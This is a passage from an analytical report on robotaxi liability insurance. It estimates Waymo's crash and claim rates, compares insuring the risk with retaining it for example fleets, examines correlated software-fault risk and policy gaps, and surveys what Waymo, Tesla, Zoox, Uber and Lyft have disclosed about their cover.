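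In Phoenix, Jang's weight is 0.455, the city's own rate is 2.90 reported crashes per million miles, and the overall rate is 5.59. The blended rate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37. The results for all four cities are:

| City | Miles (millions) | Weight (Z) | Own rate | Blended rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 0.455 | 2.90 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 0.394 | 6.98 | 6.14 |
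| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 0.315 | 7.23 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 0.115 | 10.15 | 6.12 |

Austin's own rate is by far the worst, but its blended rate is about the same as San Francisco's because Austin's 7 million miles give its own rate a weight of only 0.115.

The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles for crash reports, so a city's own record gets half the weight once its fleet has driven that far. Claims are about 13 times rarer, so chance affects them more, and K should be larger in roughly the same proportion, at around 700 million miles. On that assumption, Phoenix's own claims record would get a weight of about 6% instead of 46%.

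I would treat the city rates themselves with some suspicion.

Jang had no mileage by city for those eleven months, so he split the total by each city's share of all Waymo's miles through December 2025. Going by Waymo's later totals, its cars drove about 29 million miles in Los Angeles and 10 million in Austin in the first half of 2026, more than Jang assigns to either city for the whole period. The true rates in Los Angeles and Austin are therefore probably lower than the table shows, and the rate in Phoenix is probably higher. If the rates differ less between cities than the table suggests, each city's own record should also get less weight.

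### New software and new cities

Credibility weighting assumes that the risk stays roughly the same while the data accumulate. That is nearly true of human drivers, who change slowly as a group. A software release can change a robotaxi fleet overnight, and Jang treats each release as a new risk. In principle, an insurer could give each version its own rate. But about 99% of the crashes Jang studied in the federal data carry the same version label, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular update made the cars better or worse. The operator can, if it records miles and claims for every release.

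The roads a fleet drives on also change. Most recently, Waymo stopped driving on freeways (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*). Data from before, during and after its freeway service cover three different mixes of driving, and a freeway crash is likely to cost more.

A new city has no local crash record to blend, so Jang borrows data from similar cities, which a model identifies by comparing road layouts, population, commuting habits and past fatal crashes. The model pairs Boston with San Francisco, and Denver with Austin and Phoenix. The resulting ranges are very wide, with Miami's running from 0.045 to 11.3 reported crashes per million miles.

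The central estimates also look too low. They run from 0.68 for Miami to 1.18 for Boston, a fraction of the rate in any city where Waymo already operates. They probably leave out the effect of the current software version, which raises the predicted rate about sixfold in the same model. An insurer that used these figures to price a policy in Boston would badly undercharge.

Jang also tested the approach by predicting each city's crashes from the other three. Models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than one that treated every mile alike. But matching cities by similarity did no better than assuming that any new city could resemble any old one. Jang estimates that it would take about twelve cities to show whether the matching helps. For now, a plain average with a wide margin seems to work as well for pricing a new city as anything more elaborate.

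### The insurers' objection

In July 2026 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, objected to using current evidence to price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. NAMIC argued that insurers first need credible data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs, according to Washington's (2026) summary in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

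The objection is strongest on severity, the cost per claim. The Swiss Re figures cover only the number of claims, and Jang leaves their cost to future work. A fleet could have 90% fewer claims and still reduce its insurer's payouts by much less than 90%, if the remaining claims are the expensive ones or if juries award more against a technology company than against an individual driver.

The argument that robotaxi claims cost more than ordinary ones is weaker for repairs, because liability insurance doesn't pay to repair the robotaxi's own sensors, and the other car costs the same to fix whether a robotaxi or a human driver hit it. Causation may also be easier to establish than usual if the operator shares its logs.

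An insurer that charges human rates while waiting for better data is assuming that Waymo has about ten times as many claims as the study found, and the evidence is firmly against that. Credibility weighting is designed for data that are limited but still useful. An insurer could start near the human rate for an unknown operator and move toward the operator's own rate as miles accumulate. Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles, so an insurer should already be relying mostly on Waymo's own record for claim frequency. NAMIC's caution about severity still seems right.

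### Three example fleets

The calculation can be applied to fleets of three sizes. The smallest has 30 cars, slightly fewer than Zoox or Tesla had in Texas in May 2026. The second has 600, close to the number Waymo had there at the time. The largest has 20,000, the number Waymo wants by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal.

Each car drives about 50,000 miles a year, based on Waymo, which was driving more than 4 million miles a week in March 2026 and had about 4,000 cars by October. The fleet was probably smaller in March, so the real distance per car may be higher.

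At the claim rates in the Swiss Re study, the fleets should expect this many claims a year:

| Fleet | Miles a year | Property claims | Injury claims | Injury claims if the true rate is at either end of its range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cars | 1.5 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| 600 cars | 30 million | 11 | 2.4 | 0.3 to 9 |
| 20,000 cars | 1 billion | 356 | 79 | 10 to 286 |

The smallest fleet has about an even chance of going a year without a claim, and its owner would learn almost nothing from such a year about how safe the cars are. The largest fleet would have a fairly steady number of claims from year to year, but its owner would be unsure of that number until the first year's claims came in.

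The next table estimates the cost of claims by assuming an average of $7,000 for a property claim and either $30,000 or $150,000 for an injury claim. These averages do not come from robotaxi claims data. The lower injury figure is meant to resemble an ordinary car claim, and the higher one allows for a corporate defendant and a few severe injuries. The last column uses human drivers' claim rates, as an insurer might for an operator with no record. All figures exclude legal defence and damage to the robotaxis.

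| Fleet | Waymo's claim rates, $30,000 per injury | Waymo's claim rates, $150,000 per injury | Human claim rates, $30,000 per injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cars | $7,300 | $21,500 | $76,000 |
| 600 cars | $146,000 | $430,000 | $1.5 million |
| 20,000 cars | $4.9 million | $14.3 million | $50 million |

The cost is about $240 per car per year in the first column and about $2,500 in the last. A 30-car start-up has no good argument for using the first column, because it can't assume it will match Waymo, and its 1.5 million miles a year are too few to prove much about its own software.

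The average cost of an injury is the least certain number in the table. If two of the large fleet's 79 injury claims cost $10 million each, the average would rise from $30,000 to about $280,000, and the year's total from $4.9 million to nearly $25 million. Waymo's record suggests that a billion miles would bring about 11 crashes with a serious injury or a death, whoever was at fault, so two such claims in a year are plausible. At the same rate, the 30-car fleet would have one serious crash in about 60 years, but that crash could cost more than the company is worth, which matters a good deal when it decides how much to insure.

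The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent. A faulty update could cause hundreds of cars to make the same kind of mistake in the same week, as when Waymo's cars kept driving into standing water. Of the three fleets, the 20,000-car one has the most predictable ordinary claims, but it could also lose the most from a single faulty update.

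## Choosing how much risk to keep and how much to insure

After estimating its claims, an operator has to decide which ones to pay out of pocket, and each arrangement ties up its funds differently.

### Five ways to divide a loss

| Arrangement | Who pays the injured person | Who handles the claim | Money the operator ties up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full commercial policy | The insurer, up to the limit | The insurer | The premium |
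| Large deductible | The insurer, which then bills the operator | Usually the insurer | A smaller premium, plus collateral |
| Self-insured retention with excess cover | The operator, then the insurer above the retention | The operator, until the loss passes the retention | A smaller premium, plus its own reserves |
| Captive | The captive, or an outside insurer that issues the policy for it | The outside insurer or a claims firm | The captive's capital, often plus collateral |
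| Full self-insurance | The operator | The operator or a claims firm | Reserves for every claim, plus any proof the state requires |

A large deductible and a self-insured retention can leave the operator with the same share of a loss, but they work differently if the operator runs out of money. The insurer still owes the injured person the full amount under a deductible, according to *self insured retentions versus deductibles*, a guide from the insurance reference publisher IRMI. Under a retention, the insurer owes nothing until the operator has paid its part.

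Insurers that sell large deductibles ask for collateral, usually a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the operator does not. In an example from IRMI, a company that expects $1 million of losses within its deductible has to post about $1.5 million. The collateral also grows over time. *Large deductible programs* (2021), by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, describes how each new year's expected losses are added to what the company still owes from earlier years.

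Suppose an operator expects $1 million of deductible losses a year and pays each year's claims in equal parts over three years. Before any margin, it would have to post collateral of $1 million in the first year, $1.67 million in the second and $2 million from the third. An insurer that trusts the operator's finances might reduce the collateral by one year's payments, which would bring the $2 million down to $1 million.

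A retention needs no collateral, and the operator chooses its own lawyers. Insurance Journal's *Large Deductible Versus Self-Insured Retention* (2021) adds that a retention usually saves slightly more premium, because the operator pays for the defence instead of the insurer. Under the usual terms, those legal bills don't count toward the retention. If an operator with a $500,000 retention spends $200,000 on lawyers and settles a claim for $400,000, it pays the whole $600,000 itself.

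A deductible also reduces the insurer's coverage, but a retention does not. In IRMI's example, the insurer covers up to $9 million under a $10 million limit with a $1 million deductible, and the full $10 million if the operator has a $1 million retention instead. A retention, unlike a deductible, has to appear on the certificate of insurance that the operator shows its partners.

State law can limit an operator's options. IRMI notes that some states require auto insurers to pay from the first dollar, which rules out a retention unless the company qualifies as a self-insurer. Texas probably also rules out a retention for the $1 million of cover it requires during a ride. The *Texas Motor Vehicle Safety Responsibility Act* bars a policy from making the insurer's payment depend on the insured company satisfying a judgment first, but the insurer can collect reimbursement afterwards, so a deductible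 would work. The Act doesn't apply to cover above the required amount, so the operator could arrange that part as it liked.

About 90% of Fortune 500 companies have a captive, according to *Captive Insurance Companies*, a guide from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Uber, which has one, funds nearly 95% of its own risk, according to Consumer Watchdog (2026), an advocacy group critical of the company.

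Most captives are not licensed to sell auto insurance in every state, so a licensed insurer often issues the policy for them, which is called fronting. The fronting insurer still owes the injured person if the captive fails, so it asks for collateral as well as a fee, commonly 6% to 10% of the premium. *Challenges of Reinsurance and Fronting in Captive Insurance Programs* (Wright, 2024) reported that finding a fronting insurer could take four or five months and that trucking companies had particular trouble. Robotaxi start-ups would probably find it at least as hard as trucking companies do.

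### What each fleet would pay

The price of a policy starts from the claims the insurer expects:

premium = expected losses ÷ (1 − the share of the premium that goes to expenses and profit)

An operator that keeps the risk avoids that share but takes on costs of its own:

cost of keeping the risk = expected losses + claims handling + the cost of holding reserves + the cost of being ready for a bad year

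US industry totals give a starting point for estimating the share of premiums that covers an insurer's expenses and profit. In 2025, property and casualty insurers spent 25.8% of their premiums on underwriting and general expenses, according to NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026). Claims handling took about another 9%, based on totals in the same report. Assuming a 5% profit brings the share to about 40%, so the insurer would charge about $1.67 for each dollar of expected claims.

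The comparison below uses the three example fleets and the claim rates from the Swiss Re study. It also rests on these assumptions:

- An injury claim costs $150,000 on average. Of every 100 such claims, 97 cost $30,000 and three cost $4 million.
- Claims handling costs the operator 16% of its losses, the industry average, and never less than $50,000 a year.
- The operator pays claims two years after the crash on average, and money held in reserve earns 6 percentage points less than it would in the business.
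- The two smaller fleets keep $4 million ready for one severe claim. The largest fleet expects 2.4 severe claims a year and keeps enough for six, a number it would exceed in about one year in 100.

| Yearly cost | 30 cars | 600 cars | 20,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected losses | $21,500 | $430,000 | $14.3 million |
| Claims handling | $50,000 | $69,000 | $2.3 million |
| Holding reserves | $2,600 | $52,000 | $1.7 million |
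| Being ready for a bad year | $240,000 | $240,000 | $0.9 million |
| **Total for keeping the risk** | **$314,000** | **$791,000** | **$19.2 million** |
| **Premium for a full policy** | **$36,000** | **$717,000** | **$24 million** |

On these figures, the smallest fleet should clearly buy insurance, the largest should keep most of its risk, and the 600-car fleet could do either. Most of the difference comes from the money a company must keep ready for a bad year. A 30-car company needs as much as a 600-car company, while an insurer can spread that cost over thousands of customers.

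The $36,000 quote is optimistic, since no insurer would assume that an unknown start-up drives as safely as Waymo. An insurer that assumed human claim rates would expect about $257,000 of losses from the same fleet and charge a premium of about $428,000, or $14,000 per car. A founder who is sure the cars match Waymo's would then think it cheaper to keep the risk, at an expected cost of $314,000. But if the insurer turned out to be right about the claim rate, keeping the risk would cost about $577,000.

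The largest fleet's saving from keeping its risk is also less certain, because commercial auto insurers have been charging less than their costs. NAIC reports that claims alone took 71% of commercial auto liability premiums in 2025, or $1.41 of premium for each dollar of claims instead of $1.67. At that price, the 20,000-car fleet would pay about $20.2 million for a full policy, only $1 million more than keeping the risk. If it used a captive and a fronting insurer, a fee of 6% to 10% on a $20 million premium would come to $1.2 million to $2 million, more than the saving.

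An insurer's combined ratio is its claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums. A ratio above 100 means a loss before investment income. The ratio for commercial auto liability was 113 in 2024, according to the rating agency AM Best (Insurance Journal, 2025). For the whole commercial auto line, which includes profitable cover for damage to vehicles, it was 103.5 in 2025 (Carrier Management, 2026). Insurers also had to add $2 billion in 2025 to reserves that had proved too small (Claims Journal, *US P/C Industry Books Best Result in a Decade*, 2026).

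An operator can buy cheap cover while it's available, but it shouldn't plan on prices staying low. Commercial auto premiums have risen every quarter for fifteen years, according to a brokers' survey that the NAIC cites, and the 6.6% increase in the last quarter of 2025 was the largest of any line of insurance. Insurers may also charge more than average for a risk they have little experience with.

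### How large a retention each fleet could bear

An operator can also keep the small claims and insure the large ones. The right dividing line depends partly on how much its claims vary from year to year. If crashes are independent, a fleet that expects n claims a year will typically have about √n more or fewer, so the variation relative to the expected number is about 1/√n.

The retentions in the table are based on the assumption that one crash should cost the operator no more than a third of what it could lose in a year without cutting its service. The yearly amounts are invented, and a real operator would take them from its own accounts.

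| Fleet | Injury claims expected a year | Typical swing (1/√n) | Loss it could absorb in a year | Retention per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cars | 0.12 | 290% | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| 600 cars | 2.4 | 65% | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| 20,000 cars | 80 | 11% | $30 million | $10 million |

For the smallest fleet, a swing of 290% means no injury claims in most years and one in an occasional year. With a $50,000 retention, the company would pay for an ordinary injury itself, and its insurer would pay for a severe one.

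With a $500,000 retention, the 600-car fleet would keep about $179,000 of expected losses. Cover above the retention would cost about $415,000, and the operator's own claims handling, reserves and money for bad years would add about $161,000. The total of $755,000 falls between the $717,000 for a full policy and the $791,000 for keeping all the risk. These differences are smaller than the likely error in the assumptions, so this operator should probably decide on other grounds.

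With a $10 million retention, the largest fleet would pay for every claim in the example, including the $4 million ones. It would reach its $30 million yearly amount about once in a century, as long as crashes were independent of one another.

The 11% figure understates how much this fleet's injury costs vary because it reflects only the number of claims, not their size. Three in every 100 claims account for about 80% of the injury costs, and the number of those severe claims varies a lot. The typical swing in the fleet's injury costs is about 52%.

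### When one fault affects every car

The 1/√n rule doesn't hold when the same software drives the whole fleet. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that 3,871 vehicles were involved and that 100% of them had the defect. The fault was in every Waymo that could drive on freeways without a driver, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people near one car.

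A problem may recur after a software fix. Waymo began updating its software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. It then had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In November it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for this problem and one because the cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but an insurer would have to consider the cost if the cars had hit road workers.

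If we assume that each year's software could make the fleet's claim rate about 50% higher or lower than expected, the relative swing becomes √(1/n + 0.5²). It rises from 11% to 51% for the 20,000-car fleet and from 65% to 82% for the 600-car fleet. The 30-car fleet's swing barely changes, because luck already dominates its results. Adding cars reduces the swing that comes from luck but not the swing that comes from software.

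An operator can limit the damage from a shared fault by stopping every car at once, which an insurer of human drivers cannot do. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the work zones. It made operational changes on April 20, the same day one of its empty cars encountered a flooded road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cost of a shared fault therefore depends on how many cars crash before somebody notices the pattern. Stopping the cars costs the operator fares, which liability insurance does not cover.

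Some failures that affect many cars at once start outside the company. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road*, Waymo's cars caused gridlock during blackouts in San Francisco in December 2025 because they could not determine how to proceed when the traffic lights went dark. An event like this could produce many small claims in one evening.

One verdict could also exceed years of ordinary claims. The Benavides jury put compensation at $129 million, about nine years of expected losses for the 20,000-car fleet and 300 years for the 600-car fleet. The size of the retention hardly matters for a loss this large, because what the operator pays depends mainly on how much excess cover it has bought. The operator could also owe punitive damages, which some states do not let insurers pay.

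### Caps per incident and per year

A retention usually applies to each incident, so an operator can pay the full amount several times in a run of crashes. A yearly cap, also called an aggregate or stop-loss, limits what the operator pays this way in a year. Once the operator reaches the cap, the insurer covers further claims from the first dollar. The insurer charges extra for the cap.

A fleet-wide fault raises the question of what counts as one incident. Suppose the 600-car operator has a $500,000 retention and a policy that pays up to $5 million per incident above it, with no yearly limit on what the insurer pays. One faulty update causes seven crashes in a week. This is what the operator would owe:

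| Seven crashes from the same fault | Seven separate incidents | Seven incidents with a $1.5 million yearly cap on the retention | One incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $600,000 each, $4.2 million in total | $3.5 million | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| $4 million each, $28 million in total | $3.5 million | $1.5 million | $23 million |

Some product liability policies have a batch clause, which treats all claims from one defect as a single incident. This helps the operator when the claims are modest, because it pays only one retention. But the policy also pays its $5 million limit only once, so severe claims would leave the operator with very large uninsured losses. An operator that accepts a batch clause should buy a much higher limit.

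The yearly cap gives the most dependable result in the table, and an operator with several thousand identical cars should probably buy one. A captive needs the same protection. A banker quoted by Wright advises captive owners to have suitable stop-loss limits against catastrophic claims.

### Reasons to buy

Insurance is most useful to a company that doesn't know its own risk, such as a new operator with little data. A policy turns that uncertainty into a fixed cost for the year, although the insurer can raise the price at renewal.

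Partners may also insist that an operator buy insurance. A ride app, an airport or a bank financing the cars will often want to see an insurer's certificate, and IRMI notes that banks sometimes require the operator to disclose the size of its deductible or retention. The size matters to partners because they have to rely on the operator's own cash for that first part of each loss.

An insurer also provides staff who settle car claims every day. According to IRMI, insurers that require deductibles often do so to be involved in every significant claim. IRMI also warns that small claims can quickly become large ones. For example, a robotaxi operator with little claims experience may take too long to answer someone with a broken wrist, who then hires a lawyer.

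Buying commercial insurance also brings outside scrutiny. An underwriter can ask for test results before covering a new city or the removal of safety monitors, and refuse coverage without them. This is a useful check on the people launching the service, who are under pressure to be optimistic, because the insurer will lose money on a bad decision. Much of that benefit is lost if the insurer is only fronting for a captive, since it then has collateral against most of the loss.

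### Reasons to keep the risk

The operator knows more about its cars than any insurer does because it can see miles, near misses and claims for each software release. If its cars are safer than the insurer believes, it will overpay for coverage until the insurer is convinced. Sharing the data would convince the insurer sooner, but some companies prefer to keep it private.

Control over claims may matter more to a robotaxi company than to an ordinary taxi firm, because each lawsuit can require the company to disclose logs and internal emails about software that also drives thousands of other cars. An insurer will usually want to close a claim for the least money, while the operator may prefer to pay more to settle early, or to fight a weak claim to avoid setting a precedent. The operator can make these decisions itself for every claim that stays within its retention.

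The largest companies can also afford to self-insure. Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Robotaxis Mean for Auto Insurance* predicts that the developers of driving software and the big companies that own the cars will do so, while smaller firms that charge and clean the cars will buy insurance. The cost comparison also supports this split.

Buchanan and Myers describe a compromise in which fleet operators pay for typical accidents themselves and buy policies with high deductibles for catastrophic events across the network. This is probably the best arrangement in principle for a large fleet, but shared software failures are the hardest risk for insurers to price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) quotes an executive at the broker Aon making that point about AI providers in general. The executive said insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss, but not easily price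 linked losses from the failure of a shared system.

According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a hurricane's outside cause and measurable strength help reinsurers set a price, but a failure in shared software has neither. For robotaxis, the problem would be worst if several operators licensed the same driving system and bought cover from the same insurer, because one bad update could then lead to claims on all their policies at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers can currently manage this kind of AI risk through exclusions, but the risk is expected to grow quickly. A policy with such an exclusion would be of little use to an operator that wanted it mainly to cover a shared software failure.

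### Extending an existing fleet policy

A taxi company that adds ten robotaxis to its 200 ordinary cabs might ask its insurer to cover them under the existing fleet policy. That could be quick and cheap, but the policy will assume a human driver. Its terms may require the company to check drivers' licences and records, or limit cover to approved drivers, and a robotaxi could not meet either condition.

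A flat premium per car could be too low for a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year, and the insurer might raise it sharply at renewal. Charging by the mile is fairer, but the operator then also pays for the miles its cars drive without passengers.

The exclusions need as much attention as the price. Liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder "expected or intended". This does not rule out cover for a human driver's carelessness, but Buchanan and Myers ask whether it applies when engineers deliberately programmed the manoeuvre that hurt someone. If a car swerves away from a group of pedestrians and hits a cyclist, an insurer could argue that the software did what its designers intended. Most courts ask whether the company actually expected the injury, which should protect the operator. Some ask whether it knew that such an injury could occur, which would give the insurer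 a better argument.

The widest gaps open between policies. Suppose a hacker takes control of a robotaxi and drives it into a pedestrian. The operator might have three policies and still have trouble getting paid:

- **Auto.** This is the natural policy for a car that hits someone, but the insurer may have added an exclusion for cyberattacks.
- **General and product liability.** Standard forms usually exclude injuries from cars that the company owns or operates. Their product section generally applies to products that have left the company's hands, and a robotaxi has not.
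- **Cyber.** Most cyber policies pay for data breaches and exclude injury and property damage, on the assumption that another policy covers them.

Insurers have been widening this gap deliberately. In 2017 a British regulator told them to deal with "silent cyber", meaning cyber losses that ordinary policies might cover without mentioning them, and American regulators followed. Buchanan and Myers say that many insurers responded by excluding cyber causes from ordinary policies and selling separate cover. Separate policies make sense for an office building, where a fire and a data breach are different events, but they work badly for a robotaxi because a software failure can cause a crash.

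Some products are designed to close the gaps. The broker Marsh has offered a form called Cyber CAT that covers injuries and damage from a cyber event, though Buchanan and Myers found few policies like it in 2023. In March 2026 Marsh and the insurer Apollo launched a programme for self-driving cars on Uber's platform (Araullo, 2026, *Uber gets dedicated AV insurance as driverless ambitions scale*). It covers developers, fleet operators and vehicle manufacturers under one master policy, so they have less reason to argue over whose insurer should pay. A captive could do something similar by writing its own policy wording, but its reinsurers may still insist on the usual exclusions.

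An operator that stays with an ordinary fleet policy should ask the insurer to confirm four things in writing:

1. The policy applies when the ADS is driving and nobody is in the car.
2. The insurer will pay an injured person first, and argue afterwards about whether a defect makes it a product claim.
3. No exclusion for cyber events or software applies to injuries from a crash.
4. Programmed driving decisions do not count as expected or intended harm.

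If the insurer refuses any of these, the operator is self-insuring that part of the risk and needs reserves for it, even though it is paying for a policy.

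## What Waymo, Tesla and other operators have arranged

The underwriting structure of the largest robotaxi fleets is not public, as Changing Lanes notes, so outsiders have to infer it from interviews, announcements and permit rules. In the table, "disclosed" marks information from the company or its officers, and "reported" marks information from a journalist or critic.

| Company | Disclosed | Reported | Unknown |
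| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Fleet insurance in the US; an Allianz agreement for Europe, starting in Germany | Allianz cover for London; responsibility for its driving system on Uber | US insurers, limits and retentions |
| Tesla | A signed statement of cover in Texas; self-insurance of most vehicle defect claims, as of 2023 | No details of its Austin cover | Who insures the robotaxis, and for how much |
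| Zoox | A signed statement of cover in Texas | Nothing specific | Almost everything |
| Uber and Lyft | Each owns a captive | Uber funds nearly 95% of its own risk | Whether the captives cover robotaxi rides |

Waymo's risk chief has described an arrangement different from self-insurance, and Tesla has said it self-insures only when discussing one kind of claim. Many websites nonetheless say without qualification that Waymo or Tesla "self-insures".

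### Waymo in the United States

Tilia Gode, Waymo's risk chief, told MarketWatch in 2024, in remarks that Rogelberg quotes, that the company had cover "over the course of the driving task". She added that "Waymo is the driver". This is the clearest public statement about Waymo's American insurance. Her remarks make it unlikely that Waymo pays every claim without insurance, but its retention, the amount it pays before the insurer does, could be $100,000 or $10 million.

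Gode's description also leaves unclear who would cover some ordinary accidents that don't involve a driving mistake by the software. For example, a passenger might open the door of a stopped Waymo into a cyclist, or a depot worker might reverse a car into a colleague. A normal fleet policy would probably cover the first, because it insures the use of the vehicle. The depot firm's insurer or workers' compensation might cover the second.

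Waymo had to prove $5 million of cover for its California permits. The state accepts a policy, a bond or self-insurance, and the permits don't show which one Waymo chose. Florida requires robotaxi networks to have a policy of at least $1 million. If Waymo's Miami rides fall under that rule, it must have a policy there, though a captive insurer could still reinsure most of it.

Waymo's partnerships with large insurance groups don't show who insures its fleet against liability. In 2017 it arranged insurance through the start-up Trov, with backing from an affiliate of the reinsurer Munich Re, according to Insurance Insider's *Trov joins Google’s Waymo to cover self-driving cars*. That product covered riders for things like lost property and medical costs, so it doesn't show who would compensate a pedestrian. Waymo (2022) then announced a research partnership with Swiss Re, which led to the claims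 study used earlier to estimate claim rates, but the announcement does not make Swiss Re the fleet's insurer.

In the 2022 announcement, Gode expected safer cars to produce fewer claims, leaving insurers' existing models with less data. With fewer claims, a safe operator takes longer to prove that it deserves a lower price. Waymo can partly get around this by sharing data with an insurer on near misses and minor contacts.

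Alphabet reports Waymo in a segment called Other Bets, together with several unrelated businesses, so investors cannot tell from its accounts what Waymo spends on premiums or claims.

### The Allianz agreement

Waymo has disclosed more about its plans for Europe. In September 2026 it announced an agreement with Allianz Partners, the Allianz group's assistance and travel insurance arm. Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, describes four areas of work:

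1. Insurance and risk management, including motor fleet cover, general and product liability, and new kinds of policy for self-driving services.
2. Digital claims handling.
3. Safety research with the Allianz Center for Technology, which may publish joint findings once there is operating data.
4. Recovery of stranded vehicles.

When the operator also wrote the software, as Waymo did, buying motor and product liability cover from one insurance group could prevent a dispute between two insurers over which policy should pay. Separate limits and deductibles could still make the choice of policy matter to Waymo.

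Allianz's *Safety, trust, and liability* argues that whoever puts the vehicle on the road should be strictly liable, and that insurance should pay before the companies sort out recourse among themselves. By October 2025, Allianz was already insuring test fields in Germany, Norway and Singapore, though insuring a test field is a much smaller commitment than insuring a public taxi fleet.

It is less certain whether the agreement covers London. Browning reports that the work starts in Germany and that the companies said the model could later extend to other European markets, but mentions London only as a city where Waymo is testing and preparing a service. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, summarises Waymo's announcement without mentioning London or Munich. A German investor article, *Allianz-Aktie* (2026), also reports that the commercial service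 will start in Munich, with other markets following.

PYMNTS, however, wrote in late October that Allianz Partners would supply fleet and product liability insurance for both the London and Munich launches. The article came out six weeks after the announcement and may have had newer information, but it also gave wrong figures for American state insurance minimums. The London cover has been reported but, unlike the German cover, not disclosed. Waymo's test cars in London must already have an insurer, because British law requires private companies to have one.

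Waymo's timetable for Munich gives Allianz an unusually gradual start. According to *Servus München* (2026), the company would first drive its cars manually, then test the software with specialists behind the wheel, and aim to open to the public towards the end of 2027. During the manual stage, the risk is that of a human driver in an unfamiliar city. Because the risk changes when the software takes over, and again when the specialist gets out, a single premium for all three stages would make little sense.

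The companies have not published the policy's limits, deductible or price, so it is unclear whether Waymo is transferring most of the risk to Allianz or mainly paying to use a licensed insurer's name and claims staff while its own group reimburses most losses. Allianz's handling of claims is consistent with either arrangement, since insurers often handle claims for companies that bear their own losses.

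### Tesla

Tesla signed the insurance statement that Texas requires, but it has not publicly disclosed how its commercial insurance for the Austin service is structured, according to Changing Lanes.

Tesla has disclosed more about its coverage for defect claims. In its annual report for 2023, it told investors that it generally self-insured product liability for its vehicles in most jurisdictions, so it would probably pay such claims itself. It also warned that it had less insurance than many other companies and that its policies could have large deductibles or retentions. If that arrangement applies to the Benavides verdict, Tesla would pay most or all of the $243 million.

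That report came out before the robotaxi service began in June 2025, and it dealt mainly with cars that Tesla sells. A robotaxi crash can also lead to an ordinary auto claim against the company running the car, and Texas probably requires a policy while a rider is aboard. So the report suggests that Tesla is comfortable keeping a lot of risk, but it does not establish that Tesla self-insures its taxis.

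Tesla also owns insurance companies that sell policies to Tesla drivers. One of them, Tesla Property & Casualty, operates in Texas and six other states. In 2025 its direct loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims before reinsurance, fell from 98.6% to 66.7%, according to S&P Global. The ratio at its sister company Tesla General Insurance, which covers four states including Arizona and Nevada, fell from 105.1% to 76.4%. The insurance business still had a net loss of $182.7 million, which it attributed partly to higher-than-expected private passenger auto claims.

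Tesla's in-house insurer could issue the robotaxi policy, much as a captive would, if its Texas licence and filings allow commercial business. There is no public evidence that it has done so. Ordinary claims would be manageable. If all 1,507 cars on the November 17 list drove 50,000 miles a year and caused claims as often as human drivers, the claims would cost about $4 million to $13 million a year, using the example costs given earlier. The higher figure is 7% of what the insurance business lost in 2025, and the real mileage is probably lower. A verdict as large as the one in Benavides would be harder to absorb, because the insurer and the company it insured would both belong to Tesla.

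When the service was young, an outside insurer would have had little data for judging its risk. Changing Lanes put the robotaxis' paid mileage at about 800,000 by mid-March 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about three liability claims, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would probably cause none. After one or two claims, an insurer still couldn't have told whether the fleet was as safe as Waymo's or only as safe as human drivers.

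### Zoox and the Cruise settlement

Zoox, the robotaxi company that Amazon bought in 2020, designs its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals. An injured person therefore has no separate carmaker or human driver to pursue, and most claims would be against one corporate group. Zoox has California testing permits, so it has met the state's $5 million requirement in one of the three accepted forms. Amazon warns in its annual reports that its liability insurance might not be adequate, but this is a general caution and does not describe Zoox's cover.

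Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco gives some idea of the limits these operators need. Cruise paid between $8 million and $12 million, according to Changing Lanes. Public accounts do not show how much of that came from insurers and how much from Cruise or General Motors. An operator with the cover in the junction-crash example (a $500,000 retention, $1 million of primary cover and $5 million of excess) would have had to pay $1.5 million to $5.5 million on top of its retention. The $1 million of cover that Texas requires during a ride would have paid about a tenth of the settlement.

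### Uber and Lyft

Uber and Lyft already finance a great deal of crash risk from rides with human drivers through captive insurers, which they own. Uber's is Aleka Insurance, and Lyft's is Pacific Valley Insurance Company. Outside insurers issue many of the policies that riders and regulators see, and the captives take back part of the risk.

When a human is driving, the ride app company typically arranges the insurance for the trip, because few drivers could afford a $1 million policy. Waymo can buy its own insurance and knows far more about the car. The app company still has reasons to insure itself, though. Someone hurt in a Waymo booked through Uber can sue Uber over how it arranged the trip or maintained the car, and Texas may require Uber to cover any gap in Waymo's policy from the first dollar.

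Uber uses the Marsh and Apollo programme for some partners. It should be most useful to small developers that could not buy a policy with a high limit on their own. Uber has not said that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta are in the programme, and a company of Waymo's size may not need it.

### Chinese operators

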